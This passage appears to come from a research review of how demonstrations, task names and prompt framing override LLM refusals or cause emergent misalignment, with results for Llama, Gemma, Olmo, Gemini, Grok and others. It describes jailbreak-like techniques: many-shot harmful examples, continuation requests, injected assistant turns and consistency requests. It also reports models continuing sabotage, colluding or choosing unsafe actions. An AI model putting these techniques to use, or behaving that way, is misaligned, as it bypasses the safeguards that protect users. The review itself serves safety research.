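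The formula also assumes that harmless examples change the odds by the same factor whether there are 8 harmful examples or 32. It therefore cannot show whether a model responds to the number of harmless examples or to the proportion of examples that are harmful.

### Why harmless examples might reduce compliance

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples lead Gemma and Llama to infer that the assistant is helpful and harmless, which makes refusal more likely. This fits the Bayesian formula if the alternative to the usual assistant is a character that behaves badly in general. Ordinary, useful answers would then be more typical of the usual assistant, so they would make refusal more likely even though they show the assistant complying.

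One result from Llama supports this idea. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, its compliance rate was 10.5 points lower than with no examples. If harmful examples raised compliance and harmless ones had no effect, the rate should not have fallen below its starting level. The harmless examples, or the longer conversation they created, must have made Llama more likely to refuse.

Another possible explanation is that Llama learned in training to refuse after demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta fine-tuned its Llama 3 models on conversations in which the assistant behaves safely after such demonstrations. However, this doesn't explain why Llama complied more often as the share of harmful examples increased. With 48 harmful and 16 harmless examples, its compliance rate was 17.0 points higher than with no examples.

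That increase also suggests that Meta's training gave the 8-billion-parameter model only partial protection. Meta reported that the training effectively neutralised even prompts with 256 unsafe examples, but its published results for this kind of test were for the 405-billion-parameter version.

Dai and Patel propose that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to withstand long series of harmful examples, but not mixtures of harmful and harmless ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two more general methods. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, and an instruction hierarchy trains it to give some sources of instructions priority over others. Either could make a model less sensitive to examples in the prompt, but there is no direct evidence that they did so in GPT-OSS.

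### The effect of preference optimisation

Dai and Patel could repeat the test with harmless examples after each stage of Olmo's later training because intermediate versions of the model are available. The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO).

| Olmo-3.1-32B after | β₂ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| Preference optimisation | −0.011 | 0.13 |
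| Reinforcement learning (finished model) | −0.012 | 0.11 |

After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests. Adding 31 of them would multiply the odds by about 1.37, which would raise a compliance rate from 40% to 48%. This effect was gone after preference optimisation.

The change from a significant result to a non-significant one is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the two estimates differ by 0.103, about ten times the standard error implied by the reported p-values. Such a change can be misleading when the estimates hardly differ.

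It is less certain that preference optimisation itself caused the change. In the abstract, Dai and Patel call it the critical stage that prevents harmless examples from raising compliance, but in the results they write only that it "coincides with" the shift. Each stage used different data as well as a different method, so the data could also explain the shift.

Ettinger and colleagues list 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations among Olmo's prompts for preference optimisation, a category they did not use for supervised fine-tuning. The preferred and rejected versions of each conversation differ only in the last turn. In half of the conversations, the earlier turns are related questions or paraphrases with their own answers, much like a prompt filled with demonstrations. Training on these pairs may have taught Olmo to respond to the last request regardless of the earlier turns. This explanation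 is speculative, since the conversations made up only about 4% of the preference prompts, but researchers could test it by repeating the training without them.

Olmo-3.1-32B's safety score fell after preference optimisation, so the change was not simply an increase in refusals. Ettinger and colleagues report that the model scored 92.1 on the developers' own safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 88.9 after preference optimisation and 89.5 in its finished form. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant also became less safe during preference optimisation, and Latif and colleagues found the same in a version trained to reason at length. A model can therefore become slightly less safe on requests given without examples (a change in β₀ in the regression) and still become less sensitive to harmless examples (a change in β₂).

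In a more controlled comparison, Nguyen and colleagues found that the training method can greatly affect refusals. They trained the same base models with either supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, another form of preference optimisation, and tested them on 420 harmful prompts, some disguised. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 34.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2% after ORPO. For Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 31.0% and 0%. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-8B, at 7.4% and 3.8%.

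These results make it more plausible that preference optimisation changed how Olmo refuses. But Nguyen and colleagues did not vary examples in the prompt, and they could not match the training data exactly, because ORPO requires pairs of answers. Their models also became safer after preference optimisation, while Olmo's safety score fell, so the effect seems to depend on the method and data.

Results from the other models suggest the same. Meta also used DPO for Llama 3, but harmless examples reduced compliance in Llama and had no clear effect in the finished Olmo model. Preference optimisation may stop harmless examples from raising compliance, but it does not determine whether they lower it.

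### Copying the format without complying

A model might refuse after many compliant examples because it picked up no pattern from them, or it might pick up a pattern and still refuse. To distinguish these possibilities, Dai and Patel started every demonstrated answer with the same words, using a neutral opening in one version and a phrase expressing willingness to help in the other. They then measured how often each model copied the opening in its refusals and, separately, in its compliant answers.

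With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, Llama copied the neutral opening in 86.9% of its refusals. When the examples contained the willing phrase, Llama began 51.5% of its refusals with it. Llama had learned from the examples how to begin an answer, but this did not lead it to comply.

Llama copied the neutral opening in 86% to 92% of all answers, whether a quarter, half or three quarters of the examples were harmful. But over the same range, its compliance rate went from 10.5 percentage points below its rate with no examples to 17.0 points above it. Copying the format and complying must therefore depend at least partly on different features of the prompt.

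Gemma almost never copied the format when it refused. The willing phrase appeared in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel conclude that refusal in Gemma overrides the patterns it learned from the examples, whereas in Llama the format and refusal are separate.

The evidence for Gemma is less clear than these percentages suggest. Gemma may leave the offer to help out of its refusals only because the offer would contradict the refusal. The neutral opening would be a better test because it fits both refusals and compliant answers. But Gemma copied that opening in at most 2.9% of all its answers, so its absence from refusals is weak evidence.

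Olmo was between the two. It copied the willing phrase in about 15% to 18% of refusals and 54% to 70% of compliant answers, depending on the mix of examples. GPT-OSS usually gave a standard refusal message and did not copy the format.

Researchers who check only the very start of an answer for a refusal phrase could miss many of Llama's refusals after such examples, and so overestimate the examples' effect on compliance. Using a classifier that covers the whole answer makes this mistake less likely.

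The willing phrase changed compliance as well as format. Compared with examples without a fixed opening, it raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and Olmo, made no difference in GPT-OSS and lowered compliance by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Both sets of examples demonstrated the same rule, which was to answer harmful requests helpfully. So the wording of the examples can affect compliance even when the rule stays the same, and can have opposite effects in different models. This is only indirect evidence about task labels, because the phrase was part of the answers rather than a name for the task.

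### What the examples taught the models

The results for Llama, Olmo and Gemma favour the mapping account, in which models learn from the examples that harmful requests receive helpful answers, over a general habit of complying. Liu's tests with a single repeated label raised the possibility that models only repeat the one kind of response they see. If so, harmful and harmless examples should have had similar effects, because both show a helpful response. But the effect depended on whether the requests in the examples were harmful.

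The finished Olmo fits this explanation best, because harmless examples made almost no difference to it. Llama and Gemma fit it less well, because they complied less after seeing answers to harmless requests. Learning only how to respond to harmful requests would not explain that drop. These two models also seem to use the examples to infer something broader, such as the character of the assistant or the type of conversation.

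A version of the label account could also explain the results. The model may infer from a series of harmful requests that such requests are normal in the conversation, as it could from a heading. It would then recognise the type of task from the requests without learning from the answers. Every harmful request in the experiment had a compliant answer, so Dai and Patel could not separate the effect of the requests from that of the answers.

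Examples in which the assistant refuses the same harmful requests, as in the test proposed earlier, would help show whether the requests alone increase compliance. If they do, compliance should still rise. A defence that adds a single demonstration of refusal is close to this test, but a proper comparison would use equal numbers of refusing and compliant examples with the same requests.

A further test would pair harmful requests with harmless, irrelevant answers, much as classification experiments use random labels. It would show whether the examples must actually answer the harmful requests to override refusals, or whether harmful requests followed by unrelated text are enough.

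Dai and Patel also never changed the name or description of the task. They found that the content of examples matters when the examples appear as ordinary conversation, but they did not test how much of that effect would remain if the prompt presented the same text as something else. Measuring that requires keeping the content fixed and changing the framing.

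## Experiments that keep the content and change its description

Liu and colleagues ran the complementary experiment, presenting the same harmful answers either as the assistant's own behaviour or as documents to consult. They measured bad answers to harmless questions rather than overridden refusals, so the experiment only indirectly tests whether task labels make models override refusals.

### Bad behaviour that spreads to other subjects

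Fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that narrow examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. They explain this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

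However, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the work by Afonin and colleagues among studies of emergent misalignment that rely on small sets of questions, often about 50 and sometimes fewer than ten. They also found that the share of the same answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and cut-off.

Liu and colleagues point out that earlier prompts both showed the model harmful answers and ended with an empty space for the assistant's next answer, so either the harmful answers or the empty space could have caused the effect.

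### The same answers as behaviour and as documents

Liu and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either personal finance or extreme sports, in one of two versions. The demonstration version presented each piece as an assistant's response to the user question that had prompted it. The document version presented the same advice, word for word, as excerpts to consult, without the questions. The researchers then asked the model 64 questions, many of them about other subjects. They did this with ten separate sets of eight pieces for each subject, which gave 640 answers in each condition.

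Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Incoherent answers stayed in the total and counted as not misaligned.

| Subject of the advice | As demonstrations | As documents | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
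| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |

The difference was positive for all ten sets of answers in both subjects. If framing had no effect, each set would be equally likely to favour either version, and the chance of all ten favouring the same one would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002.

Some of the 64 questions were close to the subject of the advice, so a model could have given bad answers to them without any broader change. But the difference was almost as large (27.4 and 30.0 points) on the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, physical risk, health or crime. It also appeared on 35 new questions with four different prompt layouts. Demonstrations produced 53% to 68% misaligned answers there, while documents produced 0% in seven of the eight combinations of layout and subject and 11.4% in the eighth. The rates were higher than on the original questions because the new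 ones came from a collection designed to bring out bad traits.

The result doesn't depend much on the judge model either. Two people rated 320 of the original answers without knowing which prompt version produced them, and a third settled their disagreements. The raters found misalignment in 31.3% of answers after finance demonstrations and 26.3% after sports demonstrations, compared with 0% and 1.3% after documents. Differences this large are hard to attribute to the scoring problems that Gupta and colleagues describe, especially since the same judge scored both versions.

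But the comparison changes more than the description, because the documents leave out the users' questions and so remove the mapping from questions to answers. Either account could therefore explain the main result. To test the label account, an experimenter has to keep the question-and-answer pairs and change only what the prompt calls them.

### Which part of the framing matters

Liu and colleagues included this comparison in another experiment, where they presented one set of finance answers to Gemini in eight ways. Some versions added a continuation request, an instruction to keep following the pattern and attitude of the earlier answers. They collected 128 answers from Gemini for each version.

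| Presentation of the harmful answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Question-and-answer demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| Log of an assistant's responses, with a continuation request | 52.3% |
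| Documents, with a continuation request | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had no effect by itself. The rate fell from 37.5% to 0.8% when the pairs were labelled as other people's cases, even though they showed the same mapping as the demonstrations, which supports the label account. The pairs labelled as negative examples are less informative, because that label amounts to an instruction not to copy them.

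The log without a request produced only 3.9%, even though it presented the answers as an assistant's, so saying that an assistant wrote something isn't enough. The demonstrations may have worked because they ended with an open space for the next response, which can lead a model to continue without an explicit request. These results all come from one model and one set of eight answers.

The next experiment resembles the four-condition design proposed at the start, but uses documents instead of demonstrations. It combined each type of document, harmful or safe, with either neutral wording or a continuation request. The safe documents covered the same subjects as the harmful ones and differed from them in length by at most two words. Gemini gave 70 answers in each condition, all to questions unrelated to the advice.

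| Documents | Wording | Finance | Extreme sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Neutral | 0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Continuation request | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe | Neutral | 0% | 0% |
| Safe | Continuation request | 0% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the prompt must both contain harmful content and invite the model to continue it. Neither the request alone nor the harmful documents alone made Gemini misbehave.

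This does not show whether the request only raised the prior or gave the documents more weight, the two effects a label can have in the Bayesian formula. In the sports test, the request raised the number of misaligned answers with harmful documents from 1 in 70 to 38 in 70, an increase of about 4.4 in the log odds. Suppose it added the same amount when the documents were safe. If the true rate of misaligned answers with safe documents and neutral wording were 0.1%, the request would raise it to about 7.6%, or five answers in 70, and the researchers would probably have noticed. If the rate were 0.01%, the request would raise it to only 0.8%, and they would probably have seen none. The zeros are therefore compatible with either effect.

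A description can also work without any examples if it specifies the bad behaviour itself. When the prompt contained only a description of a misaligned character, Gemini gave misaligned answers 68.8% of the time in the finance test and 42.2% in the sports test, compared with 41.4% and 23.4% for demonstrations in the same experiment. A continuation request, by contrast, leaves the behaviour unspecified, so the model has to get it from the surrounding text.

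### Assistant messages and tool outputs

Chat systems mark each message with a role, such as user, assistant or tool (a program the model can call, such as a search engine). Liu and colleagues put the same harmful answers in earlier assistant messages or in tool outputs, then asked the new questions with or without a continuation request. They tested Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.1, with 105 answers in each condition.

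| Model and subject | Assistant messages, no request | Assistant messages, request | Tool outputs, no request | Tool outputs, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the request almost equally whether the answers appeared in assistant messages or came from a tool. Grok followed it when they appeared in assistant messages but largely ignored it when they came from a tool. In the finance test, the request added 35.2 points with assistant messages and 1.0 with a tool, a difference of 34.3 points when calculated before rounding (95% interval 14.3 to 61.0). The sports difference was 17.1 points. Neither difference was significant at the 5% level after the researchers corrected for running several tests, so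 the size of Grok's difference is uncertain.

The judge model also missed many misaligned answers in these later experiments. A human rater checked 80 answers, chosen partly because they were hard to classify, and found 34 misaligned. The judge had flagged only 14 of those. The 20 it missed all came from conditions with a continuation request or a similar instruction, so the measured misalignment rates in those conditions are probably too low. The rater also checked five answers from Grok's tool condition and found none misaligned.

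Without a request, demonstrations given as real assistant messages had almost no effect on Gemini. Demonstrations written out as text within a single message had produced 53% to 68% misaligned answers on the same questions. Liu's *In-Context Fixation* similarly reported that two small models copied repeated labels less in a chat than in plain text. A written transcript with a blank at the end may look more like text to complete, so the rates from such transcripts may overstate how much earlier turns in a real conversation affect later answers.

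Other studies also find that a text's effect depends on where it appears. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, gave ten open models identical unauthorised instructions in different parts of the prompt. The five models designed to use tools followed the instructions 53.3% of the time when they were in a tool's description, but only 6.7% of the time when they were in its output. Grok's behaviour fits this pattern, in which models treat tool outputs as information rather than instructions.

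However, a difference between roles may not come from the role marker, because a message's role usually changes along with its position and any words that name its source. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and varied the role, position and source wording separately. When two instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either instruction. That share fell to between 23% and 63% when the instructions were in separate messages.

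Laddha and colleagues also put an operator's policy at the start of the conversation, either in a real system message, which is meant to take priority over the user's, or in a user message with a written label naming its source. In tasks about choosing tools and files, every model followed the policy 6 to 49 points less often when it was in the real system message. Models also differed by family, with Qwen 3 models mostly following the later message and OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly following the system-level one. The contrast between Gemini and Grok may likewise reflect how each company trains its models to read a conversation.

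Another possible problem is that a model may recognise that it did not write the assistant messages an experimenter has inserted. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted answers that contradicted a model's usual harmless preferences, such as a preference for independent games over large-budget ones. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the inserted answers as not its own, depending on the insertion method. It never said that an unaltered answer was not its own.

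Models often returned to their usual preference without identifying the insertion, and across models, how often they did the one was almost unrelated to how often they did the other. A model may therefore resist a fabricated history because it disagrees with the content, because it recognises the fabrication, or both. These reasons are hard to separate in experiments that put harmful answers in earlier assistant turns, including Dai and Patel's.

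### Models that show no gap

The difference between demonstrations and documents was smaller in Grok than in Gemini; for finance, Grok's difference was 10.9 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed a difference of 6.2 points when the examples stated false beliefs but almost none for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference because they gave no misaligned answers in either version.

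The evidence for those three models is only 32 answers per condition. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 32, the 95% interval for its true rate still extends to about 11%. The tests therefore rule out an effect as large as Gemini's but not one as large as Grok's. Also, if the demonstrations don't affect a model, testing it can't reveal whether their framing matters, much as GPT-OSS's low compliance made it hard to compare the hypotheses in Dai and Patel's experiment.

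Most of the open models refused or became incoherent after long series of reckless advice, and none gave consistently more misaligned answers after demonstrations than after documents, even with 128 examples. More examples did not strengthen the effect in Gemini either. With finance demonstrations, its rate of misaligned answers was about 40% with two, four or eight examples but only 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. The Bayesian formula predicts the opposite. However, the test used only one collection of examples, so the particular examples added later could also explain the fall.

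Recent Claude models also rarely continue bad behaviour when nothing in the prompt asks them to. The UK AI Security Institute placed four of them partway through research tasks where another model had written earlier steps that began to sabotage the work. Depending on the model, they actively continued the sabotage in 0% to 7% of cases, with the highest rate in Claude Mythos Preview.

Asking a model to stay consistent with earlier harmful actions can make it much more likely to choose another. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models 100 scenarios in which an agent had already taken three harmful actions, such as buying a leaked exam paper. The model then chose between two safe and two unsafe next actions. GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action under neutral instructions, but did so in 96% of scenarios when the instructions also asked for consistency with the earlier actions.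 For Claude Opus 4.7, the rate rose from 0% to 91%. When the earlier actions were safe, no model given the same request chose an unsafe action in more than 8% of scenarios.

This is the same combination Liu and colleagues found in Gemini, where neither the bad history nor the request has much effect alone. It also means that the lack of a gap in GPT-5.5 does not show that the model resists framing in general. Liu and colleagues compared demonstrations with documents in GPT-5.5 but did not report giving it a continuation request.

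Even without the request, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose an unsafe action in 76% of scenarios under neutral instructions, although this fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options. The exact rates are uncertain because each model answered each scenario only once. Claude Opus 4.7 chose unsafe actions 91% of the time in the main test but only about 70% in a later test that also used three harmful actions and the request. Rodríguez Salgado also switched off the models' written reasoning where possible, and the models only had to select an action from a list, not produce harmful material.

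### Retrieved documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, which can bring harmful text into the prompt. Liu and colleagues built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents. For each question about finance or sports, they retrieved eight documents and gave Gemini the same eight under two framings. Harmful documents made up 26% of those retrieved for finance questions and 46% for sports questions.

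When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of the finance answers and 2.6% of the sports answers were unsafe. When it instructed the model to follow the behaviour in the documents, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. These questions covered the same subjects as the documents, so the results do not show whether bad advice spread to other subjects. On the broad set of questions, 4.5% of the answers coherent enough to score were misaligned when the prompt instructed the model to follow the finance documents, compared with none when it presented them as evidence. This difference was not significant after correction.

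The retrieval test is closer to ordinary use than a prompt filled with harmful examples, because the model also received safe documents. But the documents had little effect until the prompt included an instruction to treat them as a guide to behaviour.

### From harmless questions to refusals

The large effect of a continuation request may be ordinary instruction-following. A model asked to keep the attitude and decision rule of the earlier answers will, if it complies, give reckless advice after reckless examples and sensible advice after sensible ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have found an internal mechanism, partly because steering a related pattern of activity in a smaller model did not control its behaviour. The objection applies less to the results obtained without a request, particularly the drop from 37.5% to 0.8% when the question-and-answer pairs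 were described as other people's cases.

The harmless questions also limit what these results show about refusals. A model asked how to cope with isolation abroad has no reason to refuse, so it can give a bad answer without overriding a trained refusal. Framing might matter less for requests a model has learned to decline, or it might matter more if the model needs a reason to comply.

*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) measures something closer to refusal: how often a simulated trading agent goes along with requests when pressured to collude. The study varies the messages' framing, meaning how they present the situation, for example as a gain or a loss. The agent went along with 18.3% of requests when both the history and the latest request were worded neutrally. After framed histories, it went along with 40.7% on average, even when the latest request was neutral.

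Replacing the agent's earlier refusals with compliant replies from other runs raised the rate by only 3.5 points (interval 1.0 to 6.5). The comparison suggests that the wording of the situation can matter more than a record of compliance. But a framed history differs from a neutral one in many messages, and the agent's own replies may have changed in response, so the larger effect of the framing is not due to a label alone.

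### Whether the meaning of a label does the work

Experiments on fine-tuning show that a harmless description can become a cue for bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code in response to requests that gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar teaching context. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

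In another test, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to take on an objectionable persona, with an instruction in the training prompts that made the behaviour seem expected. The persona mostly disappeared without the instruction and returned almost every time with it. In some of the trained models, it also returned after an instruction that resembled the original but said the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly reports that an invented label often triggered misaligned behaviour even when the prompt negated it. Results in both studies varied widely between training runs.

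These results show that a label can change behaviour because it resembles something from training, even when its meaning implies the opposite behaviour. But the models learned the association during fine-tuning, so the results don't show how an unfamiliar label affects a model when it appears only in a prompt.

The most direct evidence about task names and refusals comes from *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026). An OpenAI model complied in all 50 trials with one set of names, and in 42% to 52% of trials with arbitrary names or two other meaningful sets. It never complied without harmful examples.

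Together with the framing experiments, this suggests that a label's meaning can strengthen a demonstrated pattern but cannot replace it, unless the wording specifies the bad behaviour, as the character descriptions did. Most of the meaningful names worked no better than arbitrary ones, so a name does not help just by being meaningful.

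## Measurements inside the model

A compliance rate does not show why a model complied. If a new task label works by disguising a harmful request, the model should register less harm in it than usual. If the demonstrated mapping overrides the refusal, the model should register the harm as usual and still comply.

This tests only whether a label disguises the harm. An unchanged harm signal would be evidence that it doesn't, but the label could still make compliance seem expected.

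### How researchers read a model's activity

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from these numbers. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain that information, but not that the model uses it.

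Another method looks for a direction in the activations. To find one for harm, researchers average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones:

harm direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

Suppose each activation had two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number matters. A new request at (4, 7) would score 4 along this direction, closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

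Researchers can test whether the model uses a direction by applying activation steering along it, as in the persona tests. They can also copy activations from one run into another and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### Where false demonstrations take effect

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used flipped labels to find when a model departs from its usual answer. They gave 11 models (up to 20 billion parameters) as many as 40 demonstrations, either all correct or all consistently wrong, and decoded a prediction from each layer as if it were the last.

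In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false demonstrations. The two then diverged sharply, in GPT-J between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy with false demonstrations from 37.4% to 47.7%, while its average accuracy with correct demonstrations fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

Much of the effect came from attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads in late layers attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the test item and made those labels more likely. Switching off five of these heads in GPT-J narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average over 14 datasets, while switching off five random heads had little effect. In the larger GPT-NeoX, however, switching off the late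 layers raised accuracy with false demonstrations by less than one point.

GPT-J therefore seems to form its usual answer before the demonstrations change it. If refusals work the same way, the model would detect the harm first and the examples would override the refusal later, as the mapping account predicts.

However, not all heads that copy labels carry the mapping from inputs to labels. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, scored heads separately for promoting the whole set of possible labels and for favouring the correct one. They then checked how induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next, ranked on each score. The strongest tenth of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for promoting the label set, but only around the top 50% for favouring the correct label.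 Activity in induction heads is therefore weak evidence that a model is following a mapping. The five heads in GPT-J are better evidence, because on a toy task they favoured the demonstrated false label over the true one.

### Changing the answer words

In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) tested what happens inside a model when the output labels are irrelevant words. They proposed that the model first works out the answer and then translates it into the words used in the demonstrations.

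Their test combined two runs on different questions. In the first, the labels were "true" and "false", and the model was about to answer "true". In the second, "cat" stood for true and "dog" for false, and the model was about to answer "dog". The researchers copied the last token's activations from a layer of the first run into the same layer of the second. If the two runs share a stage that works out the answer, the second run should produce "cat", which neither run would have produced alone.

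In Gemma-7B, this happened most often when the researchers copied activations at around layers 18 to 20. They found the same two stages in three other base models, including Llama-3.1-70B, and on tasks that included sentiment and news topics. In another experiment, they kept the label words but changed the rule linking inputs to labels, which helped them locate the first stage. They mostly analysed cases where the model was already at least 70% accurate, so the results describe successful learning from examples.

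Halawi and colleagues' results fit this account if a model given flipped labels still classifies a favourable review as favourable internally, then outputs "negative". For refusals, this would mean that changing the answer words leaves the model's classification of harm unchanged. Unlike an answer word, a task name comes before the answer and may affect the first stage, where the model determines what the question is.

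### Examples compressed into a task vector

Examples can also produce an internal description of a task that the prompt never names. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models demonstrations of 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. They took the activations at the final token of the prompt, using an unrelated test word so that the activations would not contain the answer. They then inserted this "task vector" into a run with a new question but no demonstrations.

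With the vector inserted and no demonstrations in the prompt, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. With neither the vector nor demonstrations, they kept only 10% to 20%. In three tests, the prompt demonstrated one task and the researchers inserted the vector for another. The model mostly performed the inserted task instead of the demonstrated one, with 77% to 95% accuracy.

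The researchers also converted the vectors into the words they made most likely. The vector from French-to-English examples favoured "English", although that word was not in the prompt. A model may therefore produce its own task label from the examples. If so, renaming the task would change little when the examples are clear, though a name might matter more when they fit several tasks.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. If so, a task's name could change those weights, much like a label that changes γ in the Bayesian formula. This remains a conjecture for refusals, because the study used one-token answers and did not test misleading names.

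### Separate signals for harm and refusal

To apply the test to refusals, researchers need to measure harm separately from the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signals for the two at different places in the prompt. The harm signal was clearest at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal signal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds.

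The best evidence came from harmful requests that the models mistakenly accepted. At the end of the request, their activations resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for accepted requests, which were mostly harmless. A model can therefore comply with a request even when its activations indicate that the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests changed this harm signal very little.

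Steering harmless requests along either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse them, so the researchers could not tell from refusals alone whether the directions had different meanings. They therefore asked the model whether each request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering towards harm changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal mostly left it unchanged.

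The second result is weaker than it looks. A reader of the authors' summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, and the authors replied that the refusal direction may simply promote words typical of refusals. If so, it would favour "No" regardless of the model's judgement of harm, and the test could not show that this judgement was unchanged. The test does show that the two directions have different effects, which is enough to justify measuring both.

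Zhao and colleagues' separation of the harm and refusal signals suggests a direct test of how renaming a task works. If the new name disguises the task, the harm signal at the end of the request should fall. If the name only makes compliance seem acceptable, the harm signal should stay high while the refusal signal falls. The name has to come before the token where researchers measure harm, because in these models later text cannot affect activations at earlier tokens.

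Both patterns occur when refusals fail for other reasons. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that some prompts lower the refusal signal but leave the harm signal intact, while others lower the harm signal, which can return as the model writes its answer. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found a similar division across 18 languages. Harm was sometimes still readable but did not trigger refusal, and sometimes was no longer readable. So neither the disguise explanation nor its alternative is implausible, and a measurement taken only before the answer begins could miss a harm signal that appears later.

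A model could also register harm, form a refusal signal and still comply. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that whether two small models expressed a refusal signal depended on how their late layers represented the assistant's persona. If a series of compliant answers changes the persona, as the Bayesian work suggested, the effect of those answers might not appear in either the harm signal or the refusal signal. Models may also differ in the stage at which refusal and examples interact, since Dai and Patel found that some keep the demonstrated format when they refuse and others drop it.

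### More than one kind of refusal

Refusal may also involve more than one direction inside the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related responses, including refusals of harmful requests, replies that a question is incomplete, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

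Yet steering along any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. The model refused more harmful requests and mistakenly refused more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. A finer breakdown of the activations revealed a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and others specific to certain kinds.

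In an experiment on renaming, a fall along one refusal direction is therefore ambiguous. If a new name makes a harmful request look like an incomplete question, the signal for safety refusals might fall while the model still declines by asking for more details. Researchers would need to measure several directions, or the shared core, to distinguish this from a move towards compliance.

### Refusal across different tasks

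If refusal of harmful requests works the same way in every task, a new task name should have little effect on it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares harmful refusal, the correct refusal of a dangerous request, with over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of a safe one, such as a request to judge the sentiment of a violent sentence. The comparison used Llama-3.1-8B and covered five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, answering questions from documents, rephrasing and decoding ciphers.

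Refusals of harmful requests shared a direction across tasks, while the direction of over-refusals varied by task. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the harmful one. Over-refusals also remained close to the answered requests for the same task. A probe identified which of the five tasks the model was doing with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by the sixth.

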